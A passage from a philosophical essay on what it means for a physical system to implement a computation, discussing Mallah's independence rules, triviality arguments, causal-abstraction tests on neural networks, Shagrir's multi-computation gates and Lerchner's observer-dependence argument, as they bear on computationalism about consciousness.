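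The prime-testing scale breaks the past rule. If the pointer is at 5, the weights of 4 and 1 are on and the weight of 2 is off, so the pointer reveals all three earlier bits, but the formal value "prime" leaves four possibilities open. The empty scale that "tests" 17 breaks the rule by more, because a pointer at 0 reveals all eight bits, while the answer "prime" is compatible with any of the 54 primes below 256.

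A clock and dial break both rules. To find the left bit in the two-bit example, we have to read both the clock and the dial, and these also settle the right bit, which breaks the present rule. The same readings also give us the previous state, because we can work out where the clock was one tick ago. If the dial is at 2 and the clock at 3, the object is in state B, so a moment ago it was in state A, or 00. This breaks the other rule, because we can tell from the left bit, which is now 0, only that the previous state wasn't 11.

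The same reasoning rules out the copying system, whose regions contain a full record of the previous step, and the lamp with its strip of paper. If the count is now three, it may have been two before a press, or it may have been three with no press since. The strip records which of these happened, but the count doesn't.

The past rule is not enough on its own. Mallah explains why with an example that we can simplify to a knob and a lamp. The knob has eight positions, 0 to 7, and the lamp comes on when somebody turns the knob to 4 or above. If we label positions 4 to 7 as 2, 3, 5 and 7, label the other four as 0, 1, 4 and 6, and write each label as three bits, the lamp lights up for exactly the primes. The lamp's state carries no information about the three bits beyond whether they spell a prime, so the mapping satisfies the past rule. But all three bits come from a single knob, and anyone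 who reads one of them off the knob can read the other two, which only the present rule forbids.

Neither rule does much to restrict a computation that has only one substate. Mallah accepts that a clock that only moves forward still implements a one-bit oscillator, since we can label its successive states 0, 1, 0, 1. He mentions David Joslin's view that only something that really oscillates should count, and says we could add that restriction. He doesn't think it is necessary for complex systems, because the clock's bit can't serve as an input to any non-trivial step, such as a logic gate, unless something in the system really oscillates.

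Something similar happens with continuous quantities. If we pour water from a cone into a cylinder of the right width, its height in the cylinder is the cube of its height in the cone. But if any one-to-one relabelling of heights is allowed, many other containers also count as computing cubes. For those who care about such differences, Mallah suggests allowing only linear mappings.

### Where the rules are too strict

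Mallah describes basic independence as giving "sufficient, but not necessary, conditions". A mapping that satisfies both rules is legitimate, but so are some mappings that break them.

Small physical differences that a digital device ignores can cause a genuine implementation to fail the past rule. The output of a real AND gate might have a slightly lower voltage when both inputs are 0 than when only one is. Someone with a sensitive enough voltmeter could then learn more about the inputs than the output bit reveals, so the gate would break the rule even though it would still be an AND gate. Mallah's first version of the paper didn't address this. The revised version, deposited in May 2014, adds a clause about what he calls fine structure. It allows a physical quantity to be divided into ranges that don't overlap, provided every value within a range maps to the same formal value. The test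 for independence then considers only what someone could learn from knowing the range.

Suppose we map the weighing scale's readings 0–2 to 0 and 3–7 to 1. The bit is then 1 if the weight of 4 is on, or if both the others are. Knowing that the pointer is between 3 and 7 reveals no more than the bit does, so the scale does compute this function. For the prime-testing labels, the ranges are 0–1, 2–3, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 each on their own, since neighbouring readings from 4 up have different labels. Knowing that the pointer is in the range that contains only 5 still reveals all three bits, so this mapping still fails.

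The fine-structure clause is a sensible limit on the past rule, and it matters for brains. On the simplest textbook model, a nerve cell fires when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and its exact internal voltage may reveal a good deal about those inputs. Without the clause, the past rule might therefore disqualify the brain, the one system that every computationalist thinks is conscious.

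Inheritance loosens the present rule. Suppose exactly one bit in a grid is 1 at any time, and we map the grid to two numbers, I for the row of the 1 and J for its column. The present rule forbids this mapping because both numbers depend on every bit, so anyone who looks at the bits to find I also finds J. But the rows and columns are two different aspects of the grid itself, and we didn't invent them to get the answer we wanted.

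Mallah tests for independence by shuffling the labels. Rearranging the columns can move the 1 to a different column but keeps it in the same row, so J can change and I can't. In his terms, I inherits the row label and disinherits the column label, and J does the opposite. When we check whether someone who finds I in the grid also learns J, we ignore whatever she could learn only from the labels that I disinherits. Someone who sees the grid with its columns shuffled can still find I but can't tell what J is, so the two numbers are independent after all.

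This exception would be useless if we could create new rows and columns at will, so Mallah requires that the labels come from the underlying system. If 64 bits lie in a single line, we can number them as though they formed a square, but each bit's row and column don't count as independent, because both depend on its position along the line. For the same reason, treating the eight pointer positions of the prime-testing scale as the corners of a cube doesn't make the scale a genuine implementation.

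Mallah needs inheritance mainly because of quantum mechanics. A wavefunction assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the particles in a system, so every particle's position depends on the same physical variables. The present rule, applied literally, would imply that no real computer computes anything. But the wavefunction has a separate position label for each particle, much as the grid has labels for rows and columns. In Mallah's example, the average positions of two particles inherit different labels, so they can be independent substates that pull on each other like weights on a spring. He calls the example simplistic because a realistic mapping would also have to specify which branch of the wavefunction it concerns.

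Transference works in the opposite direction and produces new labels. *Restrictions on mappings 2* (2011), another of Mallah's blog posts, turns a single whole number into a row of bits, where bit j is 1 if the number is j and 0 otherwise. The post treats these bits as independent, although only one can be 1 at a time. Labels can also come from the way a program uses its memory. If a program stores a picture in one long line of memory cells but always finds a cell by combining two numbers, x and y, the cells may take x and y as their labels and count as a two-dimensional array.

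Transference has a weaker justification than the other exceptions. *Restrictions on mappings 2* proposes allowing any mappings that don't let an object implement arbitrary computations, and reports that direct transference certainly appears safe. The 2014 paper says that this must be checked in each case. Neither contains a proof. Mallah notes that theories of human cognition usually map the brain to a network of neurons and don't seem to need transference, so a computationalist about human consciousness could probably leave it out.

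### Sprevak's three challenges

Sprevak challenged Chalmers's combinatorial-state definition two years before Mallah's paper. He thinks it doesn't cover every kind of computer, leaves the notion of a mapping unexplained, and fails to block triviality arguments.

Sprevak objects that Chalmers's account doesn't capture the different methods computers use. Chalmers holds that we can redescribe any kind of computer as a combinatorial-state automaton. A Turing machine, for instance, has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols, and we can list the state of the head and the symbol on each square as substates. Sprevak accepts that the resulting automaton produces the same outputs but denies that it works in the same way. A Turing machine with its head at square 1 has to pass over all the squares between before it can read square 15,000, whereas one entry in a list can depend on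 any other entry immediately. The list also doesn't distinguish the head, which controls the process, from the tape, which holds the data. We could add these distinctions by hand, but a model of vision built from nested filters would need different additions, and so would MOSAIC, a theory of how the brain controls movement that uses differential equations and has no common clock. Marcin Miłkowski also finds Chalmers's model too limited for cognitive science, but he doubts that a better abstract model would be enough. He wants an account of the causal structure of the physical machines.

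Mallah's rules meet part of this challenge. He replaces lists with structured state systems, which can have substates arranged in grids, continuous fields, differential equations as transition rules, and parts that update at different times. He can write a Turing machine as a row of numbered squares plus a position and a state for the head. But the rules don't require the head and the tape to be physically different kinds of thing, as Sprevak thinks they should be. That may be a real gap for cognitive science. It matters for computationalism about consciousness only if experience depends on a distinction that these systems can't express, and Sprevak doesn't argue that it does.

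Sprevak asks what it is for a physical state to "map to" an abstract one. If the relation depended on minds, a theory that used it to explain minds would be circular, and if it is a relation to abstract objects, the theory seems to require that such objects exist. Mallah doesn't answer this challenge. He starts by requiring that a mapping exist, though he does say that observers' preferences play no role, since a suitable mapping either exists or doesn't. Stopping there is reasonable, because the same questions arise wherever scientists use numbers to describe physical things, as Sprevak partly concedes.

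The remaining challenge, which Mallah set out to meet, comes from Sprevak. He thinks that the demand for independent components is right and is the main obstacle to triviality arguments, but that requiring separate regions doesn't capture it. To show this, he divides an ordinary object into neighbouring regions, applies Putnam's argument to each, and treats whatever crosses the borders as their inputs and outputs. The argument is weaker than it looks because, as he gives it, it matches only a single run. He says that making the transitions hold counterfactually is "not hard" but doesn't show how. A change in one region would have to make the right difference in the others, and it is difficult to see how it could do so in a rock unless each region recorded its neighbours' states. The rock would then be a copying system again, which the past rule excludes. The scale is a more convincing example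 of Sprevak's point than his own construction, but the past rule excludes the scale too.

Mallah's rules work less well for genuine computers whose parts share the same space. Transference seems to apply to the virtual-memory example, since the program itself uses a pointer to find each item. AM radio is harder because the result depends on how we describe the radio field. If we describe it point by point, every bit depends on the field at the same points, and the present rule excludes the machine unless frequency can count as an inherited label. The problem does not arise if we describe the field by frequency, because each bit then has its own variable. Mallah assumes that a physical system comes with a fixed set of variables, such as the positions and velocities of its particles, and suggests describing wavefunctions by position, but he gives no general method for choosing the variables.

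## Whether needing such rules counts against computationalism

Mallah writes that the need to rule out false implementations "does not falsify computationalism", but he doesn't say that computationalism is true. He calls that question "a complicated issue" and gives up one of the best-known arguments for the theory, which concerns replacing a brain's neurons one at a time.

The inference he rejects goes like this:

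1. If every mapping counts as an implementation, every rock runs the program of a human brain, and computationalism implies that rocks have minds like ours.
2. So computationalism needs a rule that disallows some mappings.
3. So computationalism is false.

Line 3 doesn't follow from line 2. Suppose a doctor thinks that a disease spreads by close contact. If living on the same continent counted as close contact, her theory would predict that nearly everyone has the disease. She needs a narrower definition, but that isn't evidence that the disease spreads in some other way. She would have a problem only if every definition she tried either included people who had never met or left out people who shared a bed. Similarly, a critic of computationalism needs the premise that no principled rule separates genuine implementations from false ones. A principled rule is one that we have some reason to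 accept besides the fact that it saves the theory.

Putnam's theorem doesn't supply that premise. It follows from mathematics and two assumptions about physics, so it would hold whether or not consciousness depends on computation. Even someone certain of computationalism should expect loose mappings to assign every program to every rock. The theorem gives us reason to avoid definitions of implementation that allow such mappings, but very little evidence about whether computationalism is true.

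A critic could still defend the missing premise by arguing that philosophers add the rules only to rescue a theory of mind, or that nothing could refute the theory because its defenders can always revise the definition of implementation.

### Schweizer's defence of the loose definition

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, makes the first complaint. He thinks the loose definition is correct, so an object performs a computation if some mapping matches its actual states to the computation's states. The mathematical theory of computation specifies symbols and rules for changing them, but not what the symbols are made of or what they mean. For example, a machine that computes "or" when 1 means true computes "and" when 0 means true, and nothing in the machine settles which reading is correct. The loose definition adds nothing to this theory. Philosophers have proposed counterfactual,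 causal, semantic, functional and mechanistic restrictions on the definition, and Schweizer describes them all as attempts to "salvage" the computational theory of mind.

Schweizer uses the example of a bucket of water. Suppose cognitive scientists discover the program that the human mind runs. On the loose definition, the bucket runs it too. To conclude that the bucket has a mind, we also need the premise that running the right program is enough for having one. Most computationalists keep this premise and deny that the bucket runs the program. Schweizer drops the premise. He points out that geologists have no tidy condition that suffices for being a tectonic plate, and biologists have none for being a brain, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds.

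He does restrict mappings, but only within a particular science. A psychologist who models the brain as a computer should map the program's inputs to real questions and its outputs to real answers. The program's inner states should correspond to steps in the causal path that neuroscientists find between the two, not to cosmic rays passing through the skull. The model then predicts what the person will say and which brain state will come next. The psychologist can accept that a bucket also implements the program and dismiss this as irrelevant.

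The psychologist can say this because the bucket does nothing that needs a psychological explanation. But the reply doesn't work for consciousness. If running the right program is enough for pain, it matters whether the bucket is in pain, even if nobody needs the pain to explain what the bucket does. Schweizer isn't offering a theory of experience. He treats a mind as a collection of abilities, such as using language and planning, that creatures have to different degrees. Anyone who follows him in dropping the extra premise gives up computationalism about consciousness, because the theory is that premise applied to experience.

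Schweizer's restrictions are still useful to a computationalist because they exclude the bucket for reasons unrelated to consciousness. He also accepts that predictive success is objective. Treating a desktop computer as a computer greatly improves our predictions of its future states, and treating a stone as one doesn't. A computationalist could therefore accept his use of "implementation" for the loose relation and say that consciousness depends on the stricter one. But she can't accept his further claim that the stricter relation depends on the goals of whoever is explaining, because whether somebody is in pain doesn't depend on anyone's goals in explaining it.

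### Reasons that do not mention consciousness

A change to a theory is ad hoc if the only reason for it is that the theory would otherwise fail. We can test whether the rules are ad hoc by asking whether somebody with no opinion about consciousness would want them.

The counterfactual requirement is easy to accept without a theory of mind. Campero and colleagues give the example of multiplication. A machine that multiplies must reliably give the right answer for every input, so matching 3 × 3 = 9 once isn't enough.

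The rule against the prime-testing scale passes too. Suppose a shop sold an ordinary kitchen scale as a prime tester, with a chart that marked each pointer reading as "prime" or "not prime". A customer would complain that the chart was doing the testing. Mallah gives the same reason for his rules, that the physical system should do the computing, not the mapping. He says he was looking for a rule because he wanted to defend computationalism about the mind, but the customer's complaint supports the rule whatever his motive was.

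Researchers who study computation in nature reached a similar restriction by another route. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, consider cells, insect colonies, slime moulds and human societies, which nobody designed as computers and which come with no instructions for reading them. They define what it takes for such a system to carry out a computation g. We encode a starting state y of the computation as a physical state, let the physical dynamics f run, and decode the result:

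decode(f(encode(y))) = g(y)

This must hold for every y. The definition is still extremely permissive, because the encoding could work out the final answer in advance, and the physical system would then not have to change at all. Wolpert and Korbel say that researchers very often rule this out, usually without stating it, by not allowing any non-trivial computation to be "hidden" in the encoding and decoding maps. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) shows that, with no limit on the decoder, a trivial Turing machine can simulate a universal one, which can run any program, because the decoder can be as complex as the universal machine and do all its computation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) applies a similar limit to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. The limit prevents the encoding from hiding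 the computation in elaborate patterns spread across an infinite grid.

Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting encoding and decoding to polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Their reason is practical. If encoding or decoding took longer, we couldn't set up the system or read off the answer in reasonable time for a long input.

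This is good evidence that philosophers of mind aren't the only people who want a rule. But the polynomial limit is too weak for computationalists. Mathematicians have known since 2002 how to test in polynomial time whether a number is prime, so the limit allows a decoder that does all the testing itself, and the kitchen scale would still count as a prime tester. Wolpert and Korbel also consider letting the maps be as powerful as the computation when the computation is hard, which would make it even easier for the maps to do the computing. And a limit on how the number of steps grows doesn't restrict a single object of fixed size, such as one brain, because a large enough table can list every answer in advance. A better rule would compare the complexity of the map with that of the computation we attribute to the object. Mallah's past rule does something like this by preventing the decoder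 from getting the inputs through the output, though it doesn't measure how much computing the decoder does.

### The mechanistic account

Philosophers of science have a different set of rules, which they call the mechanistic account. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, describe the version of the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. It has three conditions:

- The system is a mechanism with a function, so that it can break down or fail to do what it is for.
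- It can compute at least one mathematical function.
- It works on states that matter only for how they differ from one another, and not for what they are made of. The timing of a neuron's electrical spikes is an example, since a silicon circuit could reproduce it.

Dung and Kersten judge this account and its rivals by three tests. There should be a fact about whether a system computes, the computation should help explain what the system does, and laptops should count as computing while stomachs should not. None of these tests involves consciousness. Piccinini doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, so he has no computational theory of it to defend.

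Schweizer objects that Piccinini and his allies turn the features of a good explanation into conditions on all physical computation. The objection is most persuasive against the first condition. On Piccinini's view, a function is a stable contribution to an organism's goals, and a calculator gets its function from the goals of the people who make and use it. A computationalist who accepted this would have to say that whether a robot can feel pain depends partly on what people want from the robot.

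She could drop the condition about functions. The weather might then count as computing something, which is Dung and Kersten's objection to Chalmers's purely causal definition. But a computationalist about consciousness can accept that result and deny only that the weather runs the kind of computation that suffices for experience. A definition can therefore be too loose to distinguish computers from stomachs and still be strict enough for a theory of consciousness.

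### Two kinds of intuition

Some restrictions on implementation do seem ad hoc. In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, Shiller (2023) argues that a computer might have the right organisation for consciousness but implement it wrongly. As Dung and Kersten report, he proposes three constraints, all of which ordinary computers fail. The parts that play roles in the computation must not be related too indirectly to the underlying physics, they must play their roles through their own causal powers, and they must persist over time as the same parts.

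Shiller supports the constraints with a thought experiment about an enormous brain whose neurons fire in apparently arbitrary patterns. A spreadsheet contains rules for reinterpreting each neuron's state, and under these rules the activity exactly mirrors that of a human brain. The spreadsheet has no effect on the neurons. Most people would hesitate to call this brain conscious, and Shiller's constraints explain why it wouldn't be. He adds that once we accept some restrictions so that rocks don't count as running every program, we have no obvious reason to accept only the minimum needed to rule that out.

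Dung and Kersten reply that if the constraints apply to all computation, ordinary laptops don't compute anything, which is absurd. If the constraints apply only to the computations involved in consciousness, they are ad hoc, like saying that wooden parts make up a house in one sense of "make up" and concrete parts in another. They think Shiller has mixed intuitions about implementation, such as that a rock isn't running a word processor, with intuitions about consciousness, such as that a computer with the right program might still feel nothing. Anyone who trusts the second intuition should count it as evidence against computationalism rather than build it into the definition of implementation.

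The house analogy works less well if the link between computation and experience is a law of nature. Such a law might involve a narrower relation than the one that makes a laptop a computer, and Shiller notes that dualists may need different constraints on which materials properly play the functional roles. Constraints specific to consciousness are therefore coherent, but this is not evidence for any of them.

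Dung and Kersten's distinction also applies to the standard argument about rocks. Someone who denies that a rock runs a brain's program only because rocks obviously have no minds is using an intuition about consciousness to settle a question about implementation. Critics could fairly complain that a rule with no other support exists only to save the theory. The weighing scale is a better test case because our judgment about it doesn't depend on intuitions about consciousness. We deny that it tests for primes because we know where the knowledge of the primes came from.

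### Whether the definition can always be revised

The history of the definition looks suspicious because each change, from the counterfactual requirement to Mallah's exceptions, was a response to a counterexample. If defenders of computationalism can keep revising it this way indefinitely, nothing will ever refute the theory.

But the changes were constrained. A definition must exclude the scale and the clock with its dial, and it must include an AND gate with slightly uneven voltages. People can agree on these cases without first settling anything about consciousness, so a proposed definition can fail, and several have. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions wrongly excluded some computers and wrongly included the scale. Mallah says that the need to avoid false implementations strictly limits which definitions are acceptable. By contrast, he finds few such limits on how to count the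 copies of a computation in a quantum world.

The suspicion is more reasonable when a change follows evidence about consciousness. A computationalist might respond to the anaesthetised patient, who ran the computation for pain and felt nothing, by tightening the definition of implementation until the patient's brain no longer counted as running it. She would have a reason for the tighter definition if it also classified gates and scales better, but if it changed only how this patient was classified, she would be protecting the theory.

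Mallah allows that a detailed theory of the human mind might need a different definition of implementation, one better suited to continuous quantities than to digital states. He compares the variants to describing a ball as round or as rubber, both of which are true. That is fine for describing a machine, but if the variants disagree about which systems run the computation that suffices for pain, at most one of them can be right about which systems are in pain. Until computationalists choose a definition, they have a family of theories, and a result that counts against one may not count against the others. They could avoid the suspicion that they are adjusting the definition to protect their theory by fixing it before they look at the evidence.

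### Neural networks that implement every algorithm

Artificial neural networks are unusually good for testing definitions of implementation because researchers can record and change any number inside them. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard draw on work with these networks to define implementation as a relation between a causal model of the physical system and a causal model of the algorithm. We may first redescribe the system's variables using any reversible translation from an agreed class, such as rotations. We then group the new variables so that each group represents one variable of the algorithm. The system implements the algorithm if changing a group has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

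Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm labels each pair "same" or "different" and then checks whether the labels agree. To test for it in a network, a researcher can copy the value that supposedly stands for the second pair's label from a run on one input and paste it into a run on another. If the first pair in the receiving run matches and the second doesn't, the answer is "no", and pasting in "same" as the second label should change it to "yes".

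False implementations can pass tests like this. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with a small gate that compares the first pair of objects and a large gate that takes all four objects and gives the final answer in a single step. No part of the circuit compares the second pair, but anyone who reads both gates can work out whether it matches. If the first pair matches, the second pair matches when the answer is "yes"; otherwise it matches when the answer is "no". Under this translation, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. To change the first verdict, the experimenter has to fix the small gate's output and also rewire the large gate, but the results are then what the algorithm requires. Mallah's present rule excludes this case because reading the two gates to find the second verdict also reveals the first.

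Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the translation, a network implements every algorithm that has its input-output function, even under interventions that paste in values from other runs. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
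- Every layer has some setting that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps to fit.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The first two conditions let the translation recover the whole input from any layer, as the lamp's strip of paper preserved every button press. The third lets it find a setting that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The theorem resembles Putnam's fallback claim about systems with the right input-output function, except that the algorithms here have several parts and the mapping must hold in experiments on them.

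Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily they could find such mappings through training. In a small network that had learned the two-pairs task, rotations and similar linear mappings matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With a powerful non-linear mapping, the difference between layers disappeared. The same kind of mapping matched the algorithm in over 80% of interventions on an untrained network with random settings.

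They also used language models with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable numbers. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an inner variable that records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task. But even before training, when no model could do the task, non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that performs the task. They are also hard to explain unless the map supplies the algorithm, since an untrained network has learned nothing about the task.

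Other results give some hope of telling the cases apart. As the model was trained, simpler maps became good enough, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, it did badly, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. One algorithm for the two-pairs task, which merely copies the first object before computing the answer, matched in only about half of the interventions whatever map they tried. Their further experiments suggest that the map was too small, so failing to find a mapping does not show that none exists.

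One obvious rule, allowing only linear maps, seems both too strict and too loose. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a clearly non-linear way, so the rule would miss what these networks do. The rule also seems too loose because *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features of a network into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. But Sutter and colleagues conclude that, without the assumption of linearity, nobody has a principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

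Geiger, Harding and Icard count even unrestricted translations as implementations, but deny that all of them are explanatory. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces because she runs the three-step algorithm, she should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. A good mapping should therefore keep working on new inputs. Like Schweizer, they restrict what counts as an explanation rather than what counts as an implementation, so computationalists about consciousness can't simply adopt their position, though they could adopt the test. Whether a network sends arrows and faces through the same inner variable is a fact about the network, and the failure on new names shows that a mapping can fail such a test.

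These researchers needed restrictions even though none of them was defending a theory of consciousness, so needing restrictions does not show that a theory is in trouble. However, their results also show that the counterfactual requirement is not enough, even when states must be made of parts and experiments are done on every part. The researchers have not agreed on what else to require.

### When the need for rules would count against the theory

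The critic's missing premise would be true if no consistent rule existed. Showing that none exists would require a proof that every rule that lets in ordinary computers and brains also lets in rocks or scales. Putnam's theorem and the result of Sutter and colleagues are far from proving this, because both allow any mapping at all. Repeated failure to find a consistent rule would be weaker evidence. Some attempts have failed, but Mallah's two rules do exclude all the standard false cases. They may exclude too much, though, and the exceptions he adds may let the false cases back in.

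A consistent rule could also exclude brains. Computationalism would technically survive this, since it doesn't claim that computation is necessary for consciousness, but it would lose its only clear example and most of the reason to believe it. Mallah's present rule runs this risk. In the networks trained on the two-pairs task, researchers found no separate groups of neurons for the two verdicts. They found the verdicts only after rotating the whole layer, so each verdict was spread over the same neurons, and anyone who reads those neurons to find one verdict can find the other. Applied neuron by neuron, the rule excludes a network that most people in the field regard as a genuine case, and it would exclude a brain that stored information in the same way. The rule gives the right answer if directions in the layer's activity count as the variables, but then someone has to explain why those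 directions count and the two-gate circuit's invented verdict doesn't.

Finally, a rule might depend on an observer, and this worry applies to several of the rules with the best independent support. Wolpert and Korbel limit the maps because a user has to set up the system and read off the result. Piccinini's functions come from the goals of organisms, and Schweizer's restrictions come from the goals of scientists. These purposes show that the rules were not invented to save a theory of consciousness, but if a system computes only relative to somebody's purposes, then on a computational theory it is conscious only relative to them too. The theory would then have to assume a mind in order to explain any mind. Mallah's rules don't need an observer, although they mention what someone could find out from a physical state. How much someone could learn about the weights from the scale's pointer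 doesn't depend on who is in the room. Searle would reply that nothing in the room means "prime" until somebody reads the pointer that way.

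## Whether a computation exists only for an observer

Mallah's rules stop a kitchen scale from counting as a prime tester, but they don't limit a genuine device to a single computation. The simplest example is Schweizer's machine, which computes "and" or "or" depending on which symbol means true. A gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise, is an AND gate if 5 volts means 1 and an OR gate if 0 volts means 1.

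The same circuit can be read as an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on which voltage we call 0 and which we call 1. An automaton's states are only labels, and the two gates have the same pattern of transitions once 0 and 1 are swapped. Someone who thinks experience depends on that pattern doesn't have to care what we call the states.

### Two computations in the same voltages

The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a harder case in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. His example is a gate that responds to three ranges of voltage, low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To read it as an ordinary two-valued gate, we have to choose a cutoff voltage and count everything above it as 1 and everything below it as 0.

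| Inputs | Output | Cut at 5 volts | Cut at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if we set the threshold at 5 volts and OR if we set it at 2.5 volts. Both readings meet Chalmers's conditions, since every combination of inputs reliably produces the right output. Both also pass Mallah's rules. His clause about fine structure lets us treat everything under 5 volts as one value, even though we can infer from a low output that both inputs were low, which we couldn't infer from an AND gate's 0.

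Shagrir describes a second gate that computes AND at either cut. If we alternate the two kinds in a row of four, the row computes AND, AND, AND, AND with the cut at 5 volts and AND, OR, AND, OR with the cut at 2.5. Swapping names cannot turn one of these into the other. He thinks engineers could build machines of any size this way, so that the same voltages in one machine carried out both the computation of a mind and another computation just as complex. He says he has no mathematical proof of this.

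The construction is less general than he suggests. He describes another gate as computing XOR (the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1) if the cut between 0 and 1 is at 5 volts, and NAND (the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1) if it is at 2.5 volts. No gate can do both, because when one input is high and the other is in the middle range, XOR requires a high output and NAND requires a low one. Even a NOT gate can't work at both cuts, because a middle input counts as 0 at one and 1 at the other, so the output would have to be both high and low. Four voltage ranges avoid this problem because they can carry two separate bits, one for each computation. But then the machine looks like two computers that share their wires, so it is less surprising that it performs two computations.

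### How many minds

If each of the two computations suffices for a mind, computationalism implies that the machine has two minds. Shagrir also imagines a machine that runs two instances of the same mental computation in different states, so that one mind sees a wholly red ball and the other sees a wholly blue one, and neither has to know about the other.

Chalmers, whom Shagrir quotes, accepts that "a given physical hunk of matter can be associated with more than one mind", and gives the example of a future computer that runs two AI programs at once. But Shagrir thinks the additional minds would be deluded about the world and have no effect on it, and that this makes computationalism less plausible.

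Looking at the outputs does not settle which computation is the real one, because the outputs have to be interpreted too. If the gate's output drives an arm that moves whenever the voltage is above 2.5, OR seems to be the computation that matters. But if another arm moves a little for a middle voltage and a lot for a high one, we have to decide whether a little movement counts as movement. We could specify the outputs physically instead, but then a robot with metal arms could never run the same computation as a person.

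Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, think the difficulty is a general fact of physics. Their theorem is related to Putnam's but weaker: systems complex enough to compute run more than one computation at once, even under stricter definitions than his. They explain it with statistical mechanics. A system is always in one exact state, but we can group its possible states in infinitely many ways, for example by volume or by voltage. Each grouping gives a partial description of the same exact state, and nothing in physics makes one description better than another.

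Hemmo and Shenker infer that a brain would have several whole minds unless some physical fact picks out one of its computations. In their view, the brain's surroundings can't do this, because they have many features too. The electromagnetic force might link one feature of a brain to one feature of its surroundings while gravity links a different pair. Choosing between the pairs would require an interaction with something further, and the same problem would arise again. Hemmo and Shenker avoid this regress by giving up computationalism. They hold that one physical feature of the brain is identical with the experience, and that calling the process a computation is at most a convenient description.

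However, the theorem concerns how many computations a system runs, which may differ from how many minds it has. A brain that ran a billion computations would have one mind if only one of them were of the kind that suffices for experience. Under Putnam's loose definition, every computation is present, so every mind is too. Under a stricter definition, showing that a brain has a second mind would require finding a second computation of that kind in it. Shagrir's gates show at most that engineers could build a second such computation into a machine.

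Introspection doesn't tell us much about whether a brain has only one mind, either. Hemmo and Shenker say that we seem to have a single mind, but if a brain had two, each would presumably seem to itself to be the only one. Their own solution is to identify the experience with one feature among many. A computationalist can likewise identify it with one pattern of causes among many, although she must then explain which pattern it is.

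### Searle, Lerchner and the mapmaker

Searle's deeper complaint is that computation exists only in an observer's description of a system. As Preston reconstructs the argument, computation is defined by syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols, and physics doesn't determine what counts as a symbol. So people could treat a brain as though it were computing, but they could never discover that it was. On this argument, that would be true even if exactly one mapping passed Mallah's rules.

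Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, goes further and argues that computation requires somebody who is already conscious. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reasons roughly as follows:

1. At the scale of circuits and brains, quantities such as voltage vary continuously. A circuit can settle into stable states, but physics doesn't sort those states into a finite set of symbols.
2. A process is a computation only if somebody has assigned its states to such a set. Lerchner calls this alphabetization.
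3. Whoever does the assigning needs concepts for the symbols to stand for, and concepts come from experience. The concept of red, for example, comes from seeing red things.
4. So every computation depends on a being that already has experiences, the "mapmaker".
5. Nothing can produce what it depends on.
6. So computation can't produce experience.

Computationalists think that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. Lerchner thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. He thinks an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup, not its program.

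His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret them, the voltages represent a melody, the same melody played backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise. The physical events are the same each time, so he concludes that nothing in the device makes it perform one computation rather than another.

This example is weaker than Shagrir's gate. Reading the voltages as notes or as prices only changes their names. If a circuit produces each voltage from the two before it, it does so under either reading. Reading the melody backwards changes more than the names, but the mapping usually fails. Suppose the notes are C, C, G. Backwards they are G, C, C, so the same voltage would have to stand for G at the first step and C at the second. A mapping from physical states to symbols can't do that unless it also uses a clock, as Putnam-style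 mappings do.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its premises about concepts. *Computation enables action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats the mapmaker as one more layer of processing in the brain, which other software could also carry out. It quotes another critic, Alex Bogdan, who thinks Lerchner's account of concepts "risks deciding the issue by definition". That seems right, because if having a concept requires experience, and computation requires concepts, then no computational account of experience could succeed, however good its evidence.

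Lerchner says the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little person inside the head reading symbols. To explain how it gets started, he says the organism's metabolism sorts a continuous environment into discrete states without anybody choosing how. But if metabolism can do this, some physical processes draw divisions without an outside interpreter, and we need a reason why circuits can't. He describes the organism as an experiencing subject, but whether a circuit could also be one is the question his argument was supposed to settle.

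### Whether anybody has to choose

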